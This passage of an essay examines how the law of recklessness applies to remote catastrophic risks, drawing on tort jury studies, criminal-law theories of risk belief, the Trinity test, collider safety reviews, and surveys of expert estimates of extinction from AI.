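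By Hand's formula, the company was right not to make the change if a life was worth $3 million, since ten lives would then be worth $30 million. At the $9.1 million per life that the U.S. Department of Transportation later used, they would be worth $91 million, and the company should have made the change. Inflation explains part of the increase, but participants who thought $3 million was too low did not necessarily misunderstand the arithmetic.

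*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) describes another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version, but the risk ranged from a one-in-ten chance of losing $15,000 of property to a one-in-a-million chance of a $1.5 billion accident that killed 290 people. Between 74% and 78% of participants wanted punitive damages when only property was lost, compared with 95% or 96% when people died. Among about 90 judges, the figure was roughly 30% overall but 69% for the accident with 290 deaths.

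Viscusi considers these awards mistakes. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), he reports that jurors made the greatest errors when the probability was low and the loss large. Feigenson, who notes that ExxonMobil partly funded the wider research programme, replies that jurors may simply give safety more weight than it has in Hand's formula. If they counted expected harm double, the $2,000 repair would have been required. But participants were also judging with hindsight.

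These experiments are better evidence that people dislike seeing a price put on lives than that pricing lives is wrong. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the reaction unsurprising given the public anger at Ford, which had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto car on the basis of such a calculation. Simons thinks the Ford case shows the danger of setting the value of life too low, not that all such weighing is immoral.

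Punishing the analysis itself could also make people less safe. Jurors could object to the $200,000 in the fuel-tank memo because somebody had written it down, and Viscusi argues that earlier verdicts probably taught General Motors to avoid frank discussion of safety. A faulty ignition switch later caused at least thirteen deaths, and a 315-page investigative report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had also told staff to avoid the word "defect".

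## Whose estimate of the probability counts?

The Hand formula and the break-even probability both require a figure for the chance of disaster, but people may estimate the same danger very differently, as Aaronson and Häggström do for AI. Suppose the director of a project honestly puts its chance of killing everyone at 0.1%, while most informed observers put it at 5%. The first figure means 8 million expected deaths and the second 400 million. Whether the director is reckless may depend on which figure a court or a critic uses.

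### Why the facts alone give no probability

The true probability of harm can't be the standard for judging recklessness, because anyone who knew all the facts would give every outcome a probability of either zero or one, leaving quantum events aside. Johnson (2011) shows this in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* with the case of James Malone, the teenager who killed his friend in a game with a revolver. The judges put the danger at 60% or more. We now know that the cartridge was in the third chamber to come up, so the first two pulls could not have fired the gun and the third was bound to.

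The 60% figure makes sense only for someone who knows that one of the five chambers is loaded but not which one. (Johnson adds that Malone's three pulls were separate acts, with risks of 20%, 25% and 33%.) Any probability between zero and one reflects somebody's incomplete information, and lawyers disagree about whose information should count.

### The case for the actor's own belief

Alexander and Ferzan, who reject a minimum probability, would judge an actor by the risk he believed he was taking. As Johnson reports their argument, an objective risk is either illusory or arbitrary. It is illusory if it is based on all the facts, because the probability is then always zero or one, and arbitrary if it is based on what an imaginary reasonable person knows, because no principle settles which facts that person knows. In one California case, two Presa Canario dogs killed their owner's neighbour.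 A survey might show what most people know about the breed, but not whether this owner did wrong.

Their approach also fits their view that people deserve blame for showing too little concern for others. Stark (2019) illustrates this in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* with two arsonists. Parker sets fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house, hoping that the council will find the tenant a better home. He believes the neighbours may be in, but they are out. Barker makes the same choice with the same beliefs, and the only difference is that, by bad luck, her neighbours are at home.

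The actor's belief determines what size of risk we judge them for taking, but not whether taking it was justified. Stark agrees with Alexander and Ferzan on this, because otherwise the law would excuse people who care so little about others that they think extreme risks are acceptable. On the usual reading, the Code likewise requires the actor to be aware of the risk and its size, but not to be aware that it is unjustifiable.

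Simons also asks whether being aware of a risk's size requires only knowing the facts that make it large, or also recognising that it is large. Simons thinks the Code very probably requires recognition. If knowing the facts were enough, recklessness would be much closer to negligence, since a person could be reckless without drawing the obvious conclusion from what he knew.

### Must the belief be reasonable?

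Relying on the actor's own belief can be harsh on people who imagine dangers. Stark takes an example from Robinson in which a law professor sees television reports of violence in Israel but still takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, believing that he is putting them in serious danger. When he arrives, he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and that his children were never at risk. If only his belief matters, he is guilty of reckless endangerment, though Robinson thinks most people would not want to convict him.

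Stark would call a person reckless only if his belief in the risk was reasonable. Most defendants would meet this condition easily, because a belief would be unreasonable only if nobody with ordinary intelligence and a basic knowledge of the world would have formed it. The professor's guilt would therefore depend partly on how well people know the geography of Israel.

Stark's reasons are largely practical. Courts usually infer that someone saw a danger from how obvious it was. If a harmless act could be a crime because of what the person believed, prosecutors would often need a confession, and the state would have a reason to pry into ordinary life. "Reasonable" is vague, but Stark thinks vagueness does less harm in a rule that can only help defendants, and his condition would convict nobody whom Alexander and Ferzan would acquit.

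People who overestimate a real danger can still be reckless. Stark imagines Carrie, who drives past a school at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone, believing that children are outside on their break. They are in class, so the danger is smaller than she thinks. If the smaller risk she should have believed in was also unjustifiable, she is reckless about that risk.

The project director may instead have underestimated the risk, putting it at 0.1% when it was 5%. On Stark's account, a person who unreasonably underestimates a risk may be negligent about it but cannot be reckless. The director therefore isn't reckless about the 5% risk, however foolish his estimate, because he never believed in it. He could still be reckless about the 0.1% risk he did believe in, if even that was too high to justify.

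### What the known facts support

Johnson proposes that jurors work out the probability of harm from what the actor knew, rather than use his estimate or a reasonable person's. Under the Code, jurors are to assess the risk in "the circumstances known to him", whereas the rule on attempted crimes refers to circumstances "as he believes them to be". Johnson thinks the drafters chose these words deliberately. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and well founded, so jurors should leave out the actor's false beliefs, along with any facts he was unaware of.

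The resulting probability depends on what the actor knew, but it is objective in that he can be wrong about it. American judges already reason this way about police searches. They ask how much suspicion the facts known to the officer justified, and ignore how suspicious he felt.

In one of Johnson's examples, a driver overtakes on a blind bend and hits an oncoming car. She says she thought the chance of meeting one was remote. But she admits that she usually sees about twenty oncoming cars during her ten-minute commute and that overtaking would take at least twenty seconds. At two cars a minute, she would meet two-thirds of a car on average in that time. If the cars arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one is

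1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 49%.

Her estimate contradicts her own knowledge, and Johnson would judge her by her knowledge.

Johnson traces the idea to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1884 upheld the manslaughter conviction of a doctor named Pierce. Pierce had kept a patient in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days, and she died. He plausibly denied knowing that kerosene used this way was poisonous. Johnson would let jurors presume that Pierce knew what others in his community knew, unless he showed otherwise, but would not treat him as knowing whatever he could have found in a library. Johnson would instead have them ask why he went ahead without checking, when a short pause would have kept the benefits of the treatment and avoided the danger.

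John Oberdiek's test, which Stark now leans towards, uses the highest probability that a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence available to the actor. It could give a different result from Johnson's test if a warning lay unread on the actor's desk, because the warning was available to him but he did not know its contents.

Australia's federal law moves further from the actor's point of view by using a reasonable observer, who, according to the Attorney-General's Department, may have more information and far better judgement than the defendant. But a motorist who causes an explosion by lighting a cigarette while filling his car is probably negligent rather than reckless, because he almost certainly never thought of the danger.

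Johnson's approach has a weakness that matters for large risks. He imagines two mothers, Abby and Becky, who each leave a gun within reach of their children. Both have the same very good reasons for thinking their gun doesn't work, and those reasons make it 90% likely that they're right. Abby is right, so she *knows* that her gun is harmless and jurors treat this as certain, while for Becky, who is wrong, they use the 90%. Johnson considers the difference slight and accepts it because a more exact rule would confuse jurors.

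A 10% difference is not slight when the danger is extinction. If a safeguard had a 90% chance of working and did work, Johnson's rule could ignore the 10% chance that it would fail and kill everyone. Outside a courtroom, it is better to give a well-founded belief only as much weight as the evidence supports. Johnson considers this alternative but rejects it, mainly because it would be hard to explain to a jury.

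### People who think the risk is tiny

The example of the overconfident driver showed that the threshold and balancing readings can lead to different verdicts on someone who sees a risk but believes it is tiny. Simons illustrates the problem with the cases of the stabbing ceremony, the shopping cart and the quick-draw game. The judges' opinions show that none of the three cases fully resolves it.

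The defendant in the stabbing case led a religious group. He testified that he had performed the ceremony countless times over forty years without injuring anyone, and a follower said he had seen it succeed. In *People v. Strong*, Jasen (1975) wrote for six of the seven judges and ordered a new trial because jurors might find that the defendant had perceived no risk. Someone who perceives no risk isn't reckless on either reading. The judges also looked beyond his testimony for evidence of what he believed, such as his followers' faith in him and the victim's willingness to take part.

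Judge Gabrielli, who dissented, pointed out that the victim had said "No, father" just before the stabbing, and that the defendant had answered, "It will be all right, son." He compared the defendant to an archer who tries to shoot an apple off someone's head and kills the person. Gabrielli thought that a man who trusts his skill to overcome a danger is still aware of it, and is reckless.

The archer example shows the difference between the two readings more clearly than the case does. Suppose he sincerely puts the chance of killing the person at one in a thousand. On the reading that sets a 5% minimum, he is negligent at most. On the balancing reading, a jury could accept his estimate and still find him reckless, because showing off does not justify imposing even that risk on an unwilling person.

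In the shopping-cart case, a juvenile court put the fifteen-year-old on probation and ordered him to pay $716.58 for the damaged car. Simons says the boy believed in his own skill, but the boy never testified. The praise for the riders came from the only eyewitness, who said they "did very good jobs". Sult (1997), writing for two of the three judges in *In re William G.*, overturned the finding of delinquency. He held that the risk was unreasonable but not substantial, and that a substantial risk must be "different in kind" from a merely unreasonable one.

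This is a threshold in practice, though Sult named no figure. He also reasoned that only a high risk would show that the boy must have been aware of it. The third judge thought that anyone riding an unsteerable cart down a sloping, busy car park had to know he might hit a car. But the majority also found no gross deviation from how a fifteen-year-old should behave, so the boy might not have been found reckless on the balancing reading either.

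The quick-draw case is the least informative. In *Yates v. State*, Price (1981) upheld the conviction and an eight-year sentence. Yates claimed that the gun went off by accident, but he knew it was loaded and had reloaded it shortly before, and a detective testified that the gun would fire only with a deliberate pull of the trigger. Price does not discuss how large Yates thought the risk was. Jurors could have concluded that he knew the risk was large, which would make him reckless on either reading.

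### One project, two estimates

Suppose the director's project would give everyone five extra months of life if it succeeded. For people with another forty years to live, the break-even probability is about 1%, which lies between the two estimates. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × 40 years, or about two weeks per person, and the expected gain is ten times as large. At 5%, the expected loss is two years, about five times the gain.

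The table gives the verdicts under the balancing reading, assuming that the director has read the observers' evidence, that it supports their figure, and that he still honestly believes the probability is 0.1%. In the last column, his purpose is instead to win a bet.

| Approach | Chance used | Five months for everyone | Winning a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Ferzan: his own belief | 0.1% | Not reckless | Reckless |
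| Stark: his belief, if reasonable | 0.1% | Negligent at most | Reckless about the 0.1% |
| Johnson: what the known facts support | 5% | Unjustifiable, and reckless if he consciously disregarded the risk | Reckless |
| Australian guide: a reasonable observer | 5% | Probably reckless | Reckless |

With a fixed 5% minimum, his own estimate would make him negligent at most, even in the last column.

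Johnson's verdict on the five-month project is conditional because he separates whether the act was wrong from how much blame the person deserves. The known facts determine whether anyone in the director's position should have gone ahead. Jurors must then decide whether the director showed what the Code's commentary calls "insensitivity to the interests of others" or merely failed to understand what he knew. The distinction is also useful outside the law, because the director's sincerity may reduce his blame without giving anyone else a reason to let the project proceed.

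The majority could still be wrong. If the director had better evidence than the observers, the facts known to him might support a figure well below 5%. But he also knows that most informed people disagree with him. If he thought there was even a one-in-five chance that they were right, his overall estimate would be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

which is just above the break-even probability. To keep his estimate at 0.1%, he has to be practically certain that they are wrong.

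The director could also pause to find out why they disagree, as Pierce could have consulted a medical book. At present death rates, about 0.065% of people would die during a one-month delay and miss their five extra months, an average loss of a little over two hours per person. By his own estimate, the danger shortens each person's expected life by about 350 hours. A review that reduced the danger by one-hundredth would save three and a half hours per person, more than they would lose from the delay. If he knew this and refused to wait, a court could find him reckless even if it accepted his estimate of 0.1%.

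## What happened when scientists faced a remote chance of destroying the world?

Physicists have at least twice gone ahead with work that some people feared might end life on Earth. They tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and from 2000 onwards they ran powerful particle colliders. The feared disaster didn't happen either time. But a good outcome doesn't show that a risk was acceptable, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that it was reasonable to play.

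### Igniting the atmosphere

American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Earlier in the project, some of them had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life on Earth. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew by then that this could not happen.

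Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory. They compared how fast the reaction would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. Nuclei share their energy with electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to hold the radiation in. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a pessimistic value. For instance, they assumed that energetic nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a far larger bomb than anyone was then planning could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

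They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, as the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. In their report's final sentence, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström quotes that sentence to show that the people in charge of Trinity did not know the atmosphere was safe. But the report came a year after the test and also considered hydrogen bombs, so it is weak evidence of what those people knew in July 1945.

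The best-known figure for the risk comes from Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Calculation had supposedly put it slightly lower. Kent cannot see how, since the Los Alamos report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

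Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, Compton believed he was close to the limit of the risk that the Allied war effort could justify. With today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), journalists began asking whether the machine could destroy the planet. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if several speculative hypotheses were all true.

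A panel of four physicists reviewed the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the law professor Eric E. Johnson, recounts that they considered a strangelet catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and saw no reason for delay. This is a different Johnson from the one who discussed James Malone's revolver.

The panel also argued from the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions like those in a collider. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. But strangelets made by cosmic rays would be moving fast and might pass through matter harmlessly, whereas a collider could make slow ones. The limit on the risk therefore depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, derived its own limit from how often stars explode.

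The table gives the limits for RHIC's planned ten years that Kent took from both groups' work, including the panel's revised figures. The last column shows each limit multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumptions | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
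| Moon, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He objects that both groups at first presented the limits as reassuring by themselves. In its first version, the panel gave a most cautious limit of about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it. He understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get fresh approval.

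He later guessed at how the panel went wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if RHIC had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that RHIC was not almost certain to destroy the Earth, but hardly any evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk.

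The CERN group made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their main limit on the risk works out at 1 in 500 million per year, which over that period would allow a high probability of destroying the planet.

Kent thinks the authorities would clearly not have approved RHIC, despite its scientific value, if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He concludes that a risk at the CERN group's limit of 1 in 50 million should also have been unacceptable, because multiplying that probability by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the group, called this multiplication "absurd". But it is the ordinary way to calculate expected deaths, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to decide that 1 in 50 million is small enough.

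Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested comparing the risk with the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally. He starts instead from British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the chance of killing around five people to about one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year.

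### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists' answers changed. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might do so if space has hidden extra dimensions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

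In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in more detail that some kinds of stable black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Any kind that grew quickly would also form when cosmic rays hit white dwarfs, which are small, dense stars. Those black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the physicists had decided on the answer before they reviewed the risk. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, said in 2010 that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion". CERN also avoided giving probabilities. Its chief scientific officer said officials were told to describe the chance of disaster as zero, not very small.

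The 2008 paper can be read more charitably. Giddings and Mangano still gave reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, but they added arguments that would hold even if they did not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) praise this approach in *Probing the Improbable*, although they do not think it settled the matter.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. The overall probability is

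P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same doubts would hardly have changed it.

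One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. For example, scientists from Los Alamos made a mistake of model in 1954, when they expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

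The RHIC safety case contained a flaw too. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had escaped them. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but that figure too depends on their argument being sound. Small chances of error add up in a long argument. The CERN group's had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

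The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest quantity to estimate. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and most mistakes would probably make no difference. If the chance of catastrophe after such a failure were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but they think anyone who chooses a very low one should have to defend it.

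For the LHC, they calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could not find a plausible set of numbers that made the risk acceptable without substantial further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

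Ord and colleagues distinguish the risk from the LHC from the risk of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out disaster in that case either, but dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A physicist joked similarly that there was a minuscule chance the LHC would make dragons that would eat people. Johnson replies that the critics were relying on a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had proposed, not on the bare possibility that anything can happen.

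Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two safety arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments in the same field often share assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended assigning someone to play devil's advocate. He thought even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim was to exclude a global catastrophe.

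### Asking a judge to stop the collider

Opponents of the LHC sued in several places, and Eric Johnson (2009) describes the cases in *The Black Hole Case*. A Swiss court dismissed one because treaties protect CERN from being sued there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the US government's part in the project did not give her court jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". A German plaintiff tried to make Germany use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The plaintiff lost in the lower courts, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaint in 2010.

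Johnson argues that American judges can stop an activity because it endangers life. In 1946 a railway asked a federal appeals court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that supported its mine. The judges accepted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but ruled for the railway, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would forbid almost every activity, since almost all carry some risk to life.

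Weighing costs and benefits gives unstable answers. Posner did the calculation for RHIC, assuming $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years and a loss of $500 trillion if it happened. The net result is

2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −$0.1 billion,

so the experiment was not worth running. Johnson changed the benefits to $3 billion and the loss to $180 trillion, which he thought equally defensible, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Posner had valued each life at only $50,000. At the more usual $5 million, the expected loss from killing six billion people would be $30 billion.

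Johnson therefore proposes that judges, who cannot check the physics, should assess how likely the scientists are to be wrong. They would consider four possible sources of error:

- The underlying theory may be new or changing quickly.
- The work may contain mistakes, which are more likely in a long and complex argument.
- The scientists may have persuaded one another too easily.
- They may have something to gain from a finding of safety.

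He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, dismissed the danger from the LHC but warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest.

Johnson thought CERN's case looked weak by these tests. All five members of its safety group worked in its own theory division. Still, he thought disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. His questions help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, but they help little in estimating how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument were flawed. A judge who relied on them alone might stop harmless research because its reviewers were too close to it.

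### Technologies without a natural experiment

The physicists at Los Alamos had a well-tested theory of how hot matter gains and loses energy, and those at CERN could look for evidence in billions of years of natural collisions. Developers of many newer technologies have neither. Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but called for further research. Häggström notes that nobody has reliable probabilities of catastrophe for new AI models.

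*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this as a difference of degree. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements. The paper also points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so allowing for mistakes works differently than it did for the colliders. When a calculation gives one in a billion, almost any error would mean the risk is higher, but when experts say 10%, they could be wrong in either direction.

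The physicists' critics also recommended procedures that do not depend on a good theory. Kent wanted society to agree on how much risk was acceptable before anyone planned a particular experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to examine the danger well in advance. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team assess the risk objectively while another argues that the danger is real, and that the two repeatedly criticise each other's work.

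## How should a risk be judged when nobody knows its probability?

Deep uncertainty means that the evidence does not single out one probability, even roughly. Someone who rolls a die doesn't know which number will come up, but knows that each has a one-in-six chance. By contrast, one well-informed person may put the chance that a new technology will end humanity at 0.1% and another at 20%, and no experiment can show which is right.

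The first difficulty is proving that the risk was "substantial". Suppose a court required a risk of at least 5%. If the estimated range were 0.1% to 20%, prosecutors would probably lose, because they have to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and the risk might be below 5%. The defendant would therefore benefit from ignorance, including his own. A developer who had studied the danger and narrowed the range to between 6% and 20% would be easier to convict than one who had never studied it.

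If the probability needed for a risk to count as "substantial" falls as the harm grows, even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would qualify, so uncertainty about the probability would matter little to that question. It would still matter to whether the risk is "unjustifiable", because a benefit that easily outweighs a 0.1% risk may fall far short of outweighing a 20% risk.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

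The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers. The group asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some very high answers raised the mean. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

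In a *FAQ* about its method, AI Impacts says it asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that the median didn't depend on one choice of words, but not that the researchers surveyed had any special knowledge of the answer. It also matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a very similar question before the event began. Most of them had presumably come because the subject interested them.

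From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams and could win money for persuading one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of these experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The organisers had hoped that the two groups would converge,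 but they did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*.

Superforecasters' record, which can be cited as a reason to trust them over AI experts, is weaker on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that when the institute later checked predictions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups had expected slower progress. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason not to treat their lower estimate of extinction risk from AI as the safer one, although it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

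The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed sharply and had them examine each other's reasons at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a standing panel it launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

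| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a disaster could leave seven billion survivors, so the experts' figures for extinction would presumably be lower. The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress by 2100 shows how much any single figure depends on assumptions about the technology.

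*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher personal estimates from current and former researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. Averaging these estimates would be misleading because they differ in timeframe and conditions.

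Other surveys have asked about attitudes instead of probabilities, and their results seem to conflict. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and says the results suggest they are not. Both could be right, since a researcher may want to slow development for reasons other than extinction, or may give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number but never bring it up unprompted.

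Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that these are unlikely to be independent judgements, because the models learned from what people have written, including earlier surveys. Human forecasters who have read the same surveys may also repeat their estimates.

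### Are the numbers good enough to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, none of which works for extinction from AI. Insurers use past cases, but no technology has ever wiped out its makers. Comparisons with the industrial revolution or extinct animals reveal little about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

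Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is weak evidence that they can judge rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the exact probability of every event, and another who knows the same probabilities but never reports less than 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million danger as a 1% danger. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart. That number is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the forecaster's minimum, so it would still take about 10,000 forecasts to detect someone who never went below 10%.

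They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and gives a guess undeserved authority. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low estimate, but that it would apply only to today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

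Molly Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating beliefs as numbers makes people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI progress, which can soon be checked, but not for forecasts of extinction.

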